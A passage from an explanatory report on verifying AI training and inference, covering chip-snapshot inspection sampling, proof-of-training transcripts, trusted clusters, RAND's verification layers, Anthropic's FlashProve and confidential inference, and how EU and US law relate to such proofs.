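To find at least one such chip with probability p, inspectors must examine

s ≥ log(1 − p)/log(1 − x) · T_m/T

chips per period. The factor T_m/T reflects the extra chances that inspectors get when a run lasts for several periods.

For example, if the limit is 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations and a developer has 100,000 H100s that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, a 30-day run of that size occupies about 3,800 chips. Each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so a chip in the run has a 95% chance of saving at least one, and a random chip holds evidence with probability 0.038 × 0.95, or 3.6%. For a 90% chance of catching the run, inspectors need to inspect about 62 chips a month, or 760 a year. Shavit's table has 771, apparently because he used an approximation. Snapshots from before a run reaches the limit don't prove a violation, since the developer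 might have stopped there, so the guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit.

Shavit also estimated the staff needed to apply this limit worldwide. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The workload grows with the number of chips and shrinks as the limit rises. By the same formula, 10 million H100s and a limit of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would require about 1,500 inspections a year.

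### The step that needed a proof

The inspector now has a hash of a fragment of some model. A developer who has broken the rules can be expected to supply a transcript of a different, legal training run, so the scheme depends on a secure way to detect the substitution, which Shavit named *proof-of-training-transcript*. Under his definition, an honest transcript should nearly always pass, and producing a substantially different one that passes should take an impractical amount of computation. He had no protocol that met this definition.

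Verifying a developer's training transcript is harder than proof-of-learning, which was already broken. The forger would be the developer, who has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to put in the work a forgery takes. Shavit saw some advantages for inspectors. They can keep their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, and the chip can log a hash of the data and settings before training starts. His later work with Choi and Duvenaud developed the idea of committing to the data, but their tests missed small amounts of undeclared data.

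Shavit considered cryptographic proofs too inefficient for large training runs. To keep the developer's training transcript secret, he instead proposed a *trusted cluster*, a set of chips that the developer and the inspector both trust and that has no outside connection. The developer would load the transcript there, the inspector's program would replay parts of it, and only the verdict would leave the cluster.

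A zero-knowledge proof of training could replace the replay and the cluster. The developer would prove that the fragment on the chip belongs to a checkpoint from a run that used the committed data and settings. But governments would still need the snapshots and the chip registry to learn which runs to ask about.

The snapshots also have gaps. Data-centre chips run climate models and other software too, and Shavit knew of no reliable way to recognise AI training, so some chips would have to be exempt. Manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Once somebody has trained a forbidden model, others can copy and run it without leaving any trace in this system.

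### Where later proposals place proofs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, covers training and deployment on thousands of chips over several months. It divides verification into four checks. The table compares the paper's mechanisms with what a cryptographic proof could contribute.

| What inspectors must check | Mechanisms in Baker and colleagues | Could a cryptographic proof do it? |
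|---|---|---|
| Declared training and replies happened as claimed | Signed logs from chips, partial re-execution, network taps | Yes, at a high cost |
| Declared models and data follow the rules | Tests inside secure chips or trusted clusters | Yes, if a program can test the rule |
| Known data centres do no large undeclared work | Chip logs, network taps, power meters | No |
| Nobody has a large hidden data centre | Chip tracking, chips that refuse forbidden work, whistleblowers, intelligence | No |

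Baker and colleagues note that a cheat will choose whichever violation inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 99.9% of the time but a hidden data centre only 60% of the time, the cheat will build the hidden data centre. Replacing the check on declarations with a perfect proof would not change the cheat's chance of getting caught.

The team proposes six layers of verification, each of which could cover all four checks. One relies on security features inside the chips. Another uses separate network taps to record a sample of the traffic between chips, and a third uses separate sensors to measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The team does not list cryptographic proofs of computation as a separate layer.

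If power meters show that a data centre uses far more electricity than its declared work requires, inspectors have grounds to suspect undeclared work, even if nobody has declared anything false about a particular model. A proof can't provide this evidence because it only checks what has been declared. It also doesn't show which chips did the work, so a developer could do the declared training elsewhere and use the known data centre for something else.

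None of the technical layers is ready. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that picked its staff for loyalty. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), offers a first high-level design for a combined system, for readers to check for flaws before anyone tests it in a lab.

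### Proofs, trusted hardware and inspection

The case for cryptographic proofs is strongest between rivals. Trusted execution environments add little computation, but using them might require an American inspector to trust a Chinese chip maker, or the reverse. Baker and colleagues also point out that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related technologies in 2024. They add that manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw once the chip is made, and that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

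A trusted cluster avoids relying on the developer's chips, but someone has to build and guard it. The verifier would supply and secure the computers, while the developer would control the surrounding room, block radio signals and monitor what leaves. The developer would still have to bring its most valuable secrets into a facility full of the verifier's equipment. With a zero-knowledge proof, the weights stay on the developer's own machines and the verifier receives only a file, which it can check years later or pass to a third country.

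However, proofs of large training runs require far too much computation today, roughly 14 to 110 times that of the training itself on the estimates above. Shavit argues that developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%, and that the history of arms control suggests very strict verification may make compliance less likely. Re-executing a random sample takes a small share of the original computation, and rounding errors matter less when the aim is to find gross violations. For now, re-execution in a secure facility is therefore the more sensible way to check declared training, provided both sides accept the facility. In their frontier-training proposal, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues try to combine the two approaches by proving only a sample of the steps and adding a device that monitors the network.

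Anthropic has worked on trusted hardware as well as proofs. Its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design, produced with the security company Pattern Labs, that keeps prompts and weights encrypted except where the server processes them. On the inference server, only a small program called the loader has access to the decrypted data. A security chip hashes each stage of the server's start-up, and a separate key server releases the decryption keys only if the final hash matches approved software. The loader runs only programs that the company's build system has signed, and the build system signs them after several engineers have reviewed the code.

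Some AI accelerators didn't fully support this kind of protection, so Anthropic still relied on its cloud providers to secure the buildings and the software that separates virtual machines. The company described the work as early research and was exploring key servers that other organisations would manage. Confidential inference restricts who can read the prompt, but a customer has to trust the hardware and the people who approve the software. FlashProve instead proves which weights produced a reply, and it doesn't hide the prompt from the provider. Ticong reports that in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the published plan for its safety work, Anthropic had also explored a verification method different from FlashProve.

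### The uses Anthropic proposed for FlashProve

Anthropic named four main uses for FlashProve in November 2026. A working system would help with all four, but less than a reader might expect from a short description.

Outside evaluators could use proofs to confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets, but they would need proofs for replies to ordinary customers as well as for their own tests. Many safety tests also involve using tools in long tasks, which don't fit into 1,024 tokens.

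A company could use proofs to detect that an attacker had replaced the model on a server or altered its replies, but only after a false reply had gone out. The proofs would not reveal an attacker who only read the prompts.

A software developer could prove that a particular model had reviewed her code for security flaws, though the current limit would leave room for perhaps a hundred lines. Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) gives another example, a company that wants to show that an AI system approved its business plan. Either could ask many times, reword the question, and publish only the most favourable answer with its proof. A buyer should therefore ask for a fixed prompt and a record of every attempt.

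Regulators could require companies to serve only approved models. To check compliance, a regulator could pick 300 past replies at random and demand proof that an approved model produced each one. If 1% of replies came from unapproved models, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one. At FlashProve's measured speed, proving 300 full-length requests takes about 47 minutes on one H100, a trivial expense for a large company. But the regulator needs a complete list of replies to choose from. A company could omit a hidden service's replies from the list, or use an unapproved model internally, where no customer would ask for a proof.

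Infobae also reports that auditors could check commitments such as devoting a certain amount of computing capacity to a purpose. Proofs suit a promise to do at least a certain amount of work, because the company can prove each piece and the auditor can add the pieces up, as long as none is counted twice. They don't suit a promise to stay within a limit, because the company can leave out some of the work it did.

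No company has announced plans to deploy the system. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to do so. Ticong found no announcement of its use in Anthropic's commercial Claude services. The code's repository describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact.

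### What current law requires

The EU AI Act, California's and New York's laws on frontier AI, and Illinois's law on AI in employment rely on documents, public statements, penalties and access for officials. None of them requires a cryptographic proof of training or inference.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can test a model itself. A proof of inference could show that the version the Commission tested is the one customers use. A proof of training could support the summary, although someone would still have to check that the summary describes the committed data fairly.

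The Act's closest link to this technology is its requirement that providers mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. A recital (a non-binding explanatory note) lists cryptographic methods of proving where content came from among the suitable techniques. FlashProve would be an awkward way to comply, because its proof is a separate 19-megabyte file that anyone who copies the text can leave behind.

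California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. California also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and a developer could use a proof of a test result to defend its statements about that risk. Employers in Illinois must tell workers and applicants when they use AI for decisions such as hiring, and may not use it in ways that discriminate against them. A zero-knowledge fairness audit might serve as evidence that an employer's AI doesn't discriminate, but the law doesn't guarantee that a court would find it sufficient.

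The EU and California use the amount of training computation to decide which models face the strictest duties, with thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, respectively. A complete proof of training from random initial weights could show that a particular model stayed below a threshold, because it would account for every step that produced the final weights, but it couldn't show that the company had not trained a larger model.
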